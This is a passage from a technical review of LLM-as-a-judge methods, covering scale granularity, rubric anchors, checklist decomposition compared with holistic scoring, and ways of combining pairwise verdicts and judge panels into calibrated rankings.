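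A model's scores on different ranges did not always agree, even after rescaling. The average ICC between a model's rescaled scores on the three ranges was 0.96 for moral choices but 0.74 for MT-Bench. The models ran at temperature 1, so ordinary variation between runs accounts for some of the disagreement.

The study doesn't show how many levels a criterion should have. Raters could use fractions on every range, so a rater using half points had 11 possible scores on the 0–5 scale, as many as a rater using whole numbers on the 0–10 scale. The study also had no pass/fail condition. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) justifies a 0–5 scale by citing recent evidence that it is the best "discrete" scale, but this experiment didn't test discrete scales.

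### How much finer scales add

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* compares three-, five- and seven-point scales, which seven judges used to rate chatbot replies for naturalness, coherence and engagingness. The researchers tested more detailed instructions separately.

Each judge saw four versions of every prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. An item response model then estimated the quality of each reply from the judge's scores. Two measures come out of this model:

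- Prompt variation shows how much the meaning of the scores changes between versions. For each version, the researchers calculated how widely estimated quality varied among replies with the same score. They then divided the standard deviation of the four results by their mean. Lower is better, and they treat anything under 0.10 as acceptable.
- Marginal reliability is the variance of the quality estimates, divided by that variance plus the average uncertainty of an estimate. A value of 0.8 means that 20% of the total is uncertainty.

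The table averages both measures over the three criteria for six judges, leaving out GPT-4o-mini. The last column shows the marginal reliability a perfectly consistent judge would have if quality were normally distributed and the boundaries between scores were in the best possible places.

| Prompt | Prompt variation | Marginal reliability | Perfectly steady judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 3 points | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
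| Detailed instructions, 3 points | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Detailed instructions and reasoning, 3 points | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Original, 5 points | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Original, 7 points | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Detailed instructions made the judges' scores more consistent across prompt wordings but hardly changed marginal reliability. When the judges reasoned before scoring, three of the seven became even more consistent, but the other four became less so, and GPT-4o-mini's prompt variation roughly doubled.

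Moving from three points to five raised marginal reliability to about the level the arithmetic predicts, so the gain seems to come from the extra levels, which the judges used consistently enough to benefit from. (Real judges can slightly exceed the last column because different wordings may put the boundaries in different places, which in effect adds levels.) Moving to seven points brought no further gain, although a perfectly steady judge would have gained a little.

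The same arithmetic may explain the judges' low reliabilities, between 0.34 and 0.53, on the yes/no question of whether a reply was understandable. Pass/fail scoring would limit even a perfectly steady judge to 0.64 if half the replies passed, and to 0.34 if 90% did, so the low figures don't necessarily show poor judging.

The comparison of scales didn't include human ratings, so the judges' finer distinctions may not be the ones people would make.

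*PersistBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots use stored memories, offers weaker evidence for using a five-point scale. Three judge models all gave the same score to 40% of the items on that scale and to 34.5% on a six-point scale. The percentages suggest that each scale was tested on only about 30 items, and exact agreement is harder with more levels anyway.

### Describing each level

An anchor is a written description of what earns a particular score. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) concludes from tests with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B that close agreement with people requires both anchors and a reference answer. Examples can help too. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that detailed prompts with sample assessments reduced judges' average bias in toxicity ratings from 0.21 to 0.12.

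Judges don't follow anchors completely, though. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers on a scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, but left the descriptions unchanged. When they repeated the original prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave a news summary the same score 90% of the time. After the reversal, it gave the equivalent score only 65% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%. Averaging the scores from both directions makes the result less dependent on the numbering, but requires a second call. A developer could also ask for a label such as "partial" and have a program convert it to a number, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

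Anchors can also fail to cover an important case. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners gave the same exam answer 1, 7 and 8. The candidate had applied the right section of the law without naming it. Two examiners gave substantial credit for the reasoning, while the third gave almost none. A sentence in the marking scheme about answers that don't name the section could have resolved the disagreement.

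### One criterion written both ways

The findings are compatible if the right number of levels depends on the property. Pass/fail suits a property that is either present or absent, where a middle level mostly lets the judge avoid deciding. Graded answers suit a property that varies by degree, or a long text of uneven quality, such as a 7,000-word report that supports its claims well in one chapter and not at all in another. *PersistBench* similarly uses five levels for the severity of a failure and three for whether the chatbot used a helpful memory fully, partly or not at all.

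This explanation still needs a direct test, in which the same judge answers the same criteria in both formats and researchers compare each set of answers with human judgments. Sharma et al. and Verma et al. only merged levels after the judging.

The kettle criterion can be written as a pass/fail question, such as "Does the reply tell the customer that the shop will repair the kettle for free?", or as a graded one, such as "How well does the reply explain the free repair?"

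| Score | Anchor | Pass/fail verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't mention a repair, or says that the customer must pay for it | no |
| 1 | Says that the shop may be able to help with the fault, but not that the repair is free | no |
| 2 | Says that the repair is free, but doesn't fully explain how to arrange it | yes |
| 3 | Says that the repair is free and gives every step needed to arrange it | yes |

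The original reply gets a "no" or a 0. The pass/fail version is enough to find out how often a bot leaves out the repair. If two bots always mention it, only the graded version can show that one of them explains it better.

Each anchor describes something a judge can look for in the reply, while words such as "good" or "adequate" would leave the standard up to the judge. The anchors still don't cover every case, since a reply that gives every step but has the wrong address could get a 2 or a 3. A developer who sees such replies in testing should add a rule for them.

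## Controlled comparisons: whether decomposition itself does the work

Besides splitting up the judgment, checklist methods usually give the judge more detailed instructions than the holistic prompts they are compared with. Some also learn from human ratings, and most use more computation. A few experiments remove at least one of these advantages.

### Advantages that come with a checklist

The kettle checklist included an instruction to look for the free repair, but the holistic prompt didn't. A developer could give the holistic judge the same guidance by adding "a good reply mentions the free repair" to its prompt.

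Adding one sentence about what matters in a type of request can make a judge more accurate, even when it still gives a single score. In *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026), GPT-5.4 with reasoning off scored four answers to each of 1,753 requests from 1 to 10, and was correct only if it gave the best answer the highest score. The added sentence raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7%. For maths, it told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and the right final answer, and accuracy rose from 61.2% to 73.2%. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) similarly reports that adding examples and context to a rubric significantly increased judges' agreement with people, though the effect depended on the subject and the judge.

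Human ratings can also give decomposition a hidden advantage. Suppose a method asks separately about accuracy and style, then uses 500 human ratings to learn that accuracy should count three times as much. If it beats a holistic prompt that used no ratings, the ratings may explain the win. Ratings can also correct for a judge's severity. In most of the tests of graded criteria in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, every LLM judge gave lower scores on average than people did. The paper notes that LLM-Rubric, a method that learns to convert a judge's answers into each rater's scores, would correct for such a difference. But the same ratings could be used to correct a holistic score. Marcheggiani and colleagues (2026) report that decomposition brought no gain over a fair baseline, and they attribute earlier gains to training on human labels.

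The last advantage is computation, since a checklist makes many judgments where a holistic prompt makes one.

### Eight overall scores instead of one

The holistic method can also use more computation, by averaging repeated overall scores. In Lail's test, averaging eight scores raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, and adding the one-sentence criterion raised it to 83.6%. Averaging three scores achieved about two thirds of the gain from averaging eight. Eight scores cost only five times as much as one, because the prompt is charged once. GPT-5.4 nano, the cheapest model, improved the most, from 52.3% to 71.4%.

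Much of the gain from averaging probably comes from breaking ties. Lail counted every tie as wrong, and averaging eight scores cut the number of ties from 353 to 77. If every tie had been between the right answer and one other, and had been settled by random choice, one score would have been right about 82% of the time and eight scores about 84%. If all four answers had tied each time, the figures would have been about 77% and 83%. So averaging would have gained between 2 and 6 points instead of 10. This fits the evidence from essay marking, where most of a judge's error on a given essay stayed the same from run to run.

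Fewer ties still help someone who has to pick the best of four answers. But a checklist also breaks ties, so part of its advantage over a single printed score may come from that rather than from asking about separate criteria.

Three further techniques added little. Showing the judge a scored example helped slightly when the judge scored each answer once, but not when it scored each answer eight times. Passing uncertain cases from a cheap model to a better one didn't reliably beat simpler methods at a similar cost. Combining the criterion with averaging worked slightly better without the scored example.

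Lail didn't test a checklist, so the study can't show which method is better. It does show that a single holistic score, which CheckEval used in its main comparison, is a weak baseline for a method that makes ten judgments.

### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to testing decomposition alone. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labels the candidate as fully supported, partially supported or unsupported by the reference. A correct answer that omits part of the reference counts as partially supported.

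Zhang wrote four prompts with the same inputs and similarly detailed instructions, each for a single call:

- Split the answer: list the candidate's claims and check each one against the reference.
- Holistic: judge correctness, completeness and unsupported detail together, without listing claims.
- Split the reference: list the reference's claims and check whether the candidate covers each one.
- Split both.

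The test used 200 questions from each of three datasets, with two candidate answers per question. One was always an exact copy of the reference answer. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the other was wrong. On ASQA, whose questions can be read in several ways, the other covered only half of the answers. On QAMPARI, whose questions have many answers, the other gave the first half of the list.

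The table shows accuracy on ASQA.

| Judge | Split the answer | Holistic | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |

Splitting the answer was 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate than the holistic prompt and used more tokens. Splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.25 points more accurate than the holistic prompt and used 28% to 29% more tokens. GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite, when they split the answer, scored little better than the 50% a judge would get by calling every answer fully supported. GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer, compared with 87% when it split the reference.

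On QAMPARI, splitting the answer was again the least accurate method, scoring 1.75 to 7 points below the holistic prompt. The holistic prompt was already right more than 99% of the time, so splitting the reference could barely improve accuracy, and it used 63% to 69% more tokens.

The result was different on TruthfulQA, where splitting the answer was at least as accurate as the holistic prompt for all four judges, and about 3 points more accurate for Gemini Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one example, the question is which side of the road you have to drive on. The reference answer is that it depends on the country, and the candidate answer is the right-hand side. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly labeled the candidate unsupported when it split the answer, but partially supported when it judged holistically. Zhang suggests that checking each claim helps a judge notice contradictions, but the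 experiment doesn't test this.

### Why checking claims misses omissions

One ASQA question asks when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The reference answer gives 28 July 1923 for the start of construction and 26 October 1928 for the start of work on the arch. The candidate answer gives only the first date.

| Method | Claims to check | Result | Verdict by Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
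| Split the answer | Construction started on 28 July 1923 | 1 of 1 supported | fully supported |
| Split the reference | Construction started on 28 July 1923; work on the arch began on 26 October 1928 | 1 of 2 covered | partially supported |

A list of the candidate's claims can't include the missing date, because the candidate doesn't mention it. FActScore misses omissions for the same reason. Checking the claims in the kettle reply would also find no fault, because the shop's policy supports what the reply says about refunds. Splitting the policy into claims instead would produce "faulty goods are repaired free for a year", and the judge would see that the reply leaves this out.

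Splitting the reference has the opposite weakness. A reply that mentions the repair and also promises a free loan kettle would cover the whole policy, and the list would have no item for the invented promise. None of the three datasets includes an answer that covers the whole reference and adds something false, so Zhang's test could not detect this weakness.

On ASQA, splitting both the answer and the reference was less accurate than splitting the reference alone and used about a third more tokens, even though it should catch both kinds of fault. Perhaps a long list of supported claims makes an incomplete answer look better.

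### Was the comparison fair?

The holistic prompt included an instruction to consider completeness, but the main prompt for splitting the answer didn't, so Zhang tried other wordings on 50 ASQA answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time with each of the three prompts for splitting the answer, including one that explicitly asked for completeness, and 88% to 94% of the time with the three holistic prompts. Allowing longer outputs didn't close the gap either.

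The form the judge had to fill in may matter more. The holistic form had a field for "unsupported or missing points", while the decomposition form had fields only for claims in the candidate answer. Zhang tested the holistic instructions with the claim fields on the same 50 answers.

| Instructions and form | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic instructions, holistic form | 88% | 72% |
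| Holistic instructions, claim form | 80% | 62% |
| Split the answer, claim form | 78% | 58% |

Changing the form removed most of the holistic prompt's advantage, although the differences are only a few answers. A judge may overlook missing information mainly because the form has no field for it. If so, a developer could get some of the benefit of splitting the reference by adding such a field to a holistic prompt.

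### Correct or complete

Zhang's labels come from a mechanical rule, and a program that only checked whether the candidate was identical to the reference would get every label right. The judges weren't told this, so the comparison between prompts is still informative, but a judge that scores 97.5% on ASQA might not do as well on ordinary answers.

The rule also counts every omission as a fault, even though someone who asks when construction started on the bridge may be satisfied with 28 July 1923. To see how much this matters, Zhang labelled 60 of the candidates by hand and disagreed with the rule on nine, all from ASQA. Zhang labelled all nine "fully supported", while the rule gave "partially supported". One of them correctly dated the ratification of the 13th Amendment but left out when Congress had passed it, which wasn't part of the question.

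These nine labels were enough to reverse the order of the methods. The table gives the number of correct verdicts out of 60 across three judges.

| Labels | Split the answer | Holistic | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical rule | 48–53 | 50–55 | 55–59 |
| Zhang's own | 54–55 | 52–53 | 50–52 |

Under Zhang's labels, splitting the answer beat the holistic prompt by only one or two verdicts for each judge. One person did the labelling, possibly after seeing the judges' verdicts. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that splitting the answer is better, but it shows that the best method depends on whether the label means "correct" or "complete". An omission is the main fault of the kettle reply but hardly matters in the bridge answer.

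A further test used 100 model-written answers, each in a full and a shortened version, but it provides little evidence. A quarter of the shortened versions weren't shorter, and many of the full ones may not have covered the reference. The three methods matched the labels 38% to 62% of the time, while a judge that always gave the same verdict could have scored 50%.

### Five ways to use a rubric

Zhang's judges compared short answers with a reference. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), tested five grading methods on longer responses that experts had scored with a rubric. In the simplest method, the judge gets the whole rubric in one prompt and gives one score.

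Two of the four methods split the judgment into parts. One, used on school essays and replies to harmful requests, had a model turn the rubric into a tree of weighted sub-criteria. The other, used on answers to biology questions and logs of AI agents trying to order DNA, had the judge check one required item per call and a program add up the results. The remaining two only changed the prompt. In one, a model rewrote the rubric in more detail, and in the other, software used synthetic examples to search for better wording.

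The table gives the average difference from the experts' scores, as a share of the scale, averaged over five judges.

| Task | Single rubric | Split judgment | Rewritten rubric | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.5% | 25.8% |
| Harmful requests | 11.9% | 25.7% | 45.4% | 20.5% |
| Biology answers | 16.8% | 14.6% | 18.2% | 21.5% |
| DNA orders | 5.8% | 9.2% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

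The single rubric had the lowest average error on every task except the biology answers. The longer, rewritten rubric nearly quadrupled the error on harmful requests, so a longer prompt doesn't always help.

The study is weaker evidence against decomposition in general. The experts had used the original rubric, so the single prompt matched their instructions better than a tree of sub-criteria did. Software set the tree's weights from 85 synthetic examples, and Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights didn't carry over to real ones. The scoring of harmful requests may also have disadvantaged the tree. The target was the sum of three people's judgments of whether the model had complied with the request. If they usually agreed, most targets were at one end of the scale or the other, while a weighted average of nine sub-criteria tends to fall nearer the middle.

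The biology answers suited item-by-item checking because the experts' scoring guides listed between 1 and 22 items per question. Even on these answers, nearly all of the average improvement came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini improved slightly, and the larger GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o got slightly worse. With only 48 answers, the small changes could be due to chance. But the five judges became much more alike, with errors of 13.6% to 15.5% instead of 12.0% to 26.3%. CheckEval's checklists also made its judges more alike.

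### When checklists helped, and which questions didn't

A holistic judge can also use a checklist before giving its verdict. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write checklists in six different ways and tested them with eight judges. Before giving an overall verdict, a judge answered each checklist question or, if it had no checklist, explained its reasoning. Both versions ran ten times per item, so repetition gave neither an advantage.

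Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using a checklist only where the ten runs without one disagreed. The results depended on the task:

- When judges chose the better of two answers, having no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges. Selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type.
- When judges scored single answers from 1 to 5, selective use made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations.

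No way of writing the checklist was best for every judge.

The human scores may have been too noisy to show a benefit on the second task. The correlation between raters was 0.35 on the easier questions and 0.52 on the harder ones. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging three such ratings gives a reliability of about 0.62 for the easier questions and 0.76 for the harder ones. The second task also had only 250 answers, compared with 885 pairs in the first.

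Furuhashi and colleagues tested which checklist questions helped by removing them one at a time and checking whether the score from a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, moved towards or away from the human score. When a checklist as a whole had made the 1-to-5 scores worse, removing a question brought the score closer to the human score about 41% of the time. Most of the changes were small.

The unhelpful questions usually looked reasonable. Furuhashi and colleagues compared the generated questions with checklists that experts had already written for the same tasks. Of the 102 generated questions that made the scores worse, 75 matched a question the experts had written, compared with only 29 of the 56 that made the scores better.

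They conclude that the human ratings may be inconsistent, because people don't always score by the criteria they would write down. That is plausible, but a small judge may also answer a good question wrongly. And if a question has almost no effect, random variation will make it look harmful about half the time. So before deleting a question because it correlates poorly with human scores, a developer should check whether the judge answers it correctly.

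### Weak judges, agreement and diagnosis

Decomposition may still help a weak judge where it doesn't make a strong one more accurate. Malaquias Junior and colleagues argue that a holistic score needs a strong judge because it combines many qualities, while a question about one criterion is simpler. Claude 3.5 Haiku's improvement on biology answers supports this. But checking items separately made the same model worse on the DNA orders, and Furuhashi and colleagues found that checklists made small judges only slightly more accurate at comparing answers. On ASQA, the weaker judges lost the most from splitting the answer and gained the most from splitting the reference, so a weak judge depends more on being given the right list. Averaging repeated scores also helps weak judges, but none of these studies compares it with decomposition.

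Agreement between judges is a less convincing reason to decompose scoring. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges from three companies score news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogue. They first presented each rubric as a list of sub-criteria, without asking for separate answers. This slightly lowered agreement (Krippendorff's alpha), from 0.58 to 0.56 on the summaries and from 0.38 to 0.36 on the medical conversations.

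A model then rewrote the sub-criteria on which the judges had disagreed most. On the summaries, alpha rose to about 0.65, while rewriting an equal number of other sub-criteria had little effect. The rewriting therefore fixed real ambiguities, but the judges came no closer to the human experts (Kendall's tau changed by −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither the judges' agreement with each other nor their agreement with humans clearly improved.

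Judges can agree with each other because they share a tendency that people don't have. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the judges agreed with each other more than with people in all seven tests of graded criteria. On essays by English learners, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and human labels. The pattern held whether the LLM judges were given one criterion per call or the whole rubric at once.

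Diagnosis is the best remaining argument for separate criteria, because it holds even if the total score is no more accurate. *SESSE* (2026), which proposes a method for finding criteria in a judge's own mistakes, points out that two holistic judges can disagree without revealing why. With separate verdicts, a developer can see, for example, that the judges disagree about the free repair but not about politeness.

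A holistic judge can identify faults too, if the prompt asks for them. In the bridge example, the holistic judge wrote that the answer left out the date when work on the arch began. The judge that split the answer into a list of claims missed the omission. Written comments are harder to count, though. With fixed questions, a developer can calculate how many of a thousand replies left out the free repair, while free-text comments would first have to be sorted into categories. The count is useful only if the verdicts on that question are right, which the developer can check by reading a sample of the replies.

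## Experiments on combining comparisons and rankings

When a judge compares outputs in pairs, its verdicts may contradict each other, and a program still has to turn them into a ranking. Several experiments from 2026 measured how often these contradictions occur and tested ways to get better rankings from imperfect judges.

### How often judges contradict themselves

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They used 30 SummEval articles with eight summaries each. Four judges compared every pair of summaries of the same article three times each on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, which took 40,320 calls.

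Between 0.8% and 4.1% of the possible triples formed a cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion, compared with 25% for random verdicts. But between 33% and 67% of the articles had at least one cycle, which Gupta and Kumar warn is hidden by the low averages. The share of articles with cycles is less alarming than it sounds, because eight summaries make 56 triples and one odd verdict can create several cycles. For example, a judge that is consistent except for preferring the worst summary to the best creates six. A more worrying result is that Mistral Small's verdicts on the coherence of one article's summaries formed 17 cycles out of a possible 20.

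A judge whose comparisons contain few cycles can still produce a bad ranking. About 96% of Mistral Small's triples on coherence were free of cycles, but its ranking of the eight systems had a Kendall's tau of only 0.07 with the human ranking. Position bias may have contributed, since each pair was judged three times and the two orders couldn't be used equally often. A judge that always chose the summary shown first would produce no cycles if the systems always appeared in the same order.

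Gupta and Kumar then repaired the cycles by finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts, a method closely related to Kemeny's rule. Compared with ranking systems by their share of wins, the repair raised tau from 0.571 to 0.643 for Llama 3.1 70B, lowered it from 0.714 to 0.643 for GPT-4o-mini, and left it unchanged for the other two judges. Each change means that one of the 28 pairs of systems switched places. There were few cycles to repair, and eight systems are too few to reveal a small benefit. Repair also can't correct a judge that is consistently wrong.

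### Ranges built to contain the human score

In the other half of the study, the same judges scored each summary from 1 to 5, and Gupta and Kumar turned each score into a prediction set, a range of scores built to contain the human score at a chosen rate. For a rate of 90%, the method works as follows:

1. On half of the summaries, measure the distance between the judge's score and the average human score, rounded to a whole number.
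2. Find the smallest distance that covers at least 90% of those summaries.
3. On the other half, include every score within that distance of the judge's score. If the distance is 1, a score of 4 becomes the set 3, 4, 5.

If the two halves are alike, the sets contain the human score at least 90% of the time on average, though not necessarily for every kind of summary. All 16 combinations of judge and criterion met this 90% target. The table shows the average number of scores in a set.

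| Judge | Relevance | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.8 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Mistral Small | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

A set of size five excludes nothing, so the sets for consistency and fluency are nearly useless. The average set size ranges from 3.0 to 4.9 between criteria but only from 3.9 to 4.4 between judges. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the criterion matters more than the judge, and they cite the cycles as support. That support is weak, because the average cycle rate varied more between judges (1.6% to 3.5%) than between criteria (2.1% to 2.9%).

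Wide sets also don't prove that a judge is guessing. A judge that always scored two points too low would get very wide sets, even though adding two points would fix every score. This kind of severity may explain part of the result for consistency. In the CheckEval experiments, which also used SummEval, single ratings of consistency correlated with human ratings about as well as ratings of relevance did.

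The width of a set is meant to indicate doubt about a particular summary. Across all judges and criteria, width had a rank correlation of 0.576 with the judge's error. Within a single criterion, the correlation was much weaker: 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. Width therefore mostly reflects how hard a criterion is for the judges, and only slightly how hard a particular summary is.

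The method uses the same distance for every summary, so the width of a set varies only because the scale stops at 1 and 5. With a distance of 1, a score of 4 gives a set of three scores (3, 4 and 5), while a score of 5 gives a set of two (4 and 5). Gupta and Kumar suggest trusting a judge when the set has at most two scores, but here that would mean trusting every 1 and every 5. They mention that the judge's own probabilities could produce tighter sets, but they didn't test this.

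### Giving some judges more weight

Averaging several judges' verdicts gives a bad judge as much influence as a good one. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues added a reliability parameter σ for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model. With s for the strength of an output, judge k prefers i to j with probability

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i - s_j)/\sigma_k}}$$

If one output is 2 units stronger than another, a judge with σ = 1 prefers it with 88% probability, and a judge with σ = 4 prefers it with 62% probability. The method estimates all the strengths and σ values together, without human labels. If the judges compare every pair, the final order is the same as ranking the outputs by a weighted average of the judges' win probabilities, with weight 1/σₖ for judge k.

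The jury was eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters each. The table shows the rank correlation with human scores, averaged over four criteria per dataset.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Bradley–Terry on wins and losses | 0.473 | 0.573 |
| Bradley–Terry on probabilities | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| With reliability, on wins and losses | 0.483 | 0.602 |
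| With reliability, on probabilities | 0.505 | 0.598 |

The reliability parameter accounts for only part of the improvement over averaging. Plain Bradley–Terry on probabilities is equivalent to an unweighted average here, so the two methods should have tied. They probably differed because Qian, Sun and colleagues averaged the two presentation orders of each pair before fitting the Bradley–Terry models, but apparently not before computing the simple average. If so, correcting for position bias gained about 0.04 on each dataset, and weighting the judges added another 0.011 on SummEval and 0.013 on Topical-Chat.

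Gemma 2 9B alone did about as well as the full jury on SummEval, reaching 0.504, so the other seven judges added almost nothing. The jury method is still useful to a developer who has no labels and doesn't know which judge is best. It also did slightly better than calibrating each judge's probabilities with human labels, even though the calibration used labels from the test itself.

The weights correlated with the judges' accuracy at 0.72 on SummEval and 0.67 on Topical-Chat, and more strongly with their freedom from cycles, at 0.90 and 0.93. The weight also depends on how extreme a judge's probabilities are. A cautious judge that is usually right but assigns 55% will tend to get less weight than a consistent one that assigns 95%, so an overconfident judge can gain influence. The version that uses only wins and losses avoids this problem, and it did best on the engagingness of chatbot replies,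 where the judges' probabilities were especially inconsistent.

Qian, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that neither version can detect a bias that most of the judges share, such as a preference for longer answers.

### Small evaluation sets

Estimating a judge's reliability takes data, and people may have rated only a few hundred outputs for a new task. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, addresses this for judges that give scores instead of comparing pairs. AGORA is an item response model in which judges take the place of exam questions. Judge j gives an output of quality θ a score of at least k with probability

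$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_j\theta - \beta_{j,k})}}$$

The sensitivity α measures how strongly a judge's scores follow quality, and the judge's influence grows roughly with α². The thresholds β adjust for severity, so a harsh judge's 3 can count as much as a lenient judge's 4.

The older Dawid–Skene method instead estimates how often each judge gives each possible score for each possible true score. On a five-point scale, this requires a 25-cell matrix per judge, while AGORA needs five numbers. With 50 outputs, 86% of the matrix cells have fewer than five observations. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings for five judges of uneven quality.

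| Method | SummEval, all 1,600 | SummEval, 50 | Topical-Chat, all 360 | Topical-Chat, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.521 | 0.526 | 0.672 | 0.668 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest score | 0.538 | 0.545 | 0.674 | 0.672 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.555 | 0.529 | 0.695 | 0.678 |
| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.550 | 0.705 | 0.696 |

On small sets, AGORA keeps most of its advantage over the mean, while Dawid–Skene loses most of its advantage. But on SummEval with 50 outputs, dropping the highest and lowest scores was nearly as good as AGORA and requires no estimation.

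The gain also depends on which judges are in the panel. Ahn drew 30 random panels of five from a pool of 14 models. With 50 outputs, AGORA beat the plain mean by an average of 0.008 on summaries and 0.003 on dialogue, with no average gain on translations.

Ahn proposes a check that needs no human labels. It takes each judge's average correlation with the other judges, then divides the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. Suppose four judges correlate at 0.6 with each other and at 0.2 with a fifth. The four then average 0.5 and the fifth averages 0.2, so the statistic is 0.27. Across 60 random panels, AGORA's gain over the mean rose with this statistic, with a rank correlation of 0.73 on summaries and 0.61 on dialogue.

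Weighting matters most when some judges are nearly useless. When Ahn included as many as eight judges that gave random scores, the plain mean's correlation with human ratings on SummEval fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed above 0.54. With all 14 real judges, AGORA scored 0.577 and the plain mean 0.572. But a judge that correlates poorly with the others isn't necessarily bad, because it may be the one that is right.

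### Tying rankings to an absolute standard

Since ranks alone don't show how good the outputs are, *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* describes a way to add an absolute standard, using yes/no criteria, for documents that search engines return. It has three steps:

1. Rank the documents for each query in a tournament. The judge reads ten documents at a time and scores them from −5 to +5. A program keeps only the differences between scores in the same group and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them.
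2. Ask five yes/no questions about each document, from lenient to strict.
3. Shift and stretch each query's tournament scores so that they predict the yes/no answers as well as possible.

The table shows the questions with their estimated difficulty on NanoBEIR, a collection of general search tasks.

| Question about the document | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is it clearly on the query's topic? | −2.57 |
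| Does it contain specific, useful information? | −2.00 |
| Does it discuss the particular thing in the query? | −0.25 |
| Does it answer the main question directly? | 0.71 |
| Does it treat the topic in depth? | 4.12 |

A document with tournament score b has a calibrated score of τb + α, where τ and α are the same for all documents of one query. The item response formula gives the probability of a yes, with the calibrated score as the quality. Each question has the same difficulty for every query, so a calibrated score has the same meaning across queries. Since τ is always positive, calibration never changes the order of documents within a query.

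Suppose the top document for each of two queries has a tournament score of 2. The fit gives τ = 1 for both queries, but α = 0 for the first, whose documents pass many of the criteria, and α = −3 for the second, whose documents pass few. The top documents' calibrated scores are then 2 and −1. By the fitted formula, the first has an 82% chance of passing "answers the main question directly" and the second has a 12% chance.

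To test the method, 46 people graded documents without seeing any scores. The rank correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 before calibration to 0.795 after it. For individual documents from different queries, the correlation rose from 0.641 to 0.830 on NanoBEIR and by less on two other collections. Giving every query's scores the same mean and spread, without using the criteria, lowered the NanoBEIR document correlation from 0.641 to 0.515. That adjustment treats a query with no good documents like one with many.

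The human grades aren't a fully independent test, because the annotators answered questions designed to resemble the criteria. The gain is also measured against raw tournament scores, which have no common scale.

Calibration made little difference to which of two search models the method judged better on a query. In the 289 comparisons where people had a preference, using the uncalibrated scores would have changed the method's winner only seven times. The absolute standard matters for judging whether the best document is good enough, or whether one query has better results than another.

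The yes/no criteria alone distinguished about as many pairs of search models as the full method did, but they left many documents tied. The tournament broke those ties and produced a more repeatable order. When the judge evaluated six language versions of the same questions, the tournament orders had an average correlation of 0.962 between versions. For the share of criteria passed, the correlation was 0.815, or 0.888 after pooling enough answers to match the full method's number of judgments. This comparison is rare in using roughly equal computation, and it supports ranking over a checklist for repeatability, though not necessarily for accuracy.

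The method requires many LLM calls. On NanoBEIR, a query with 150 documents takes 216 calls for the tournament and 100 for the criteria. Adding new documents requires further judgments and rerunning the calibration.

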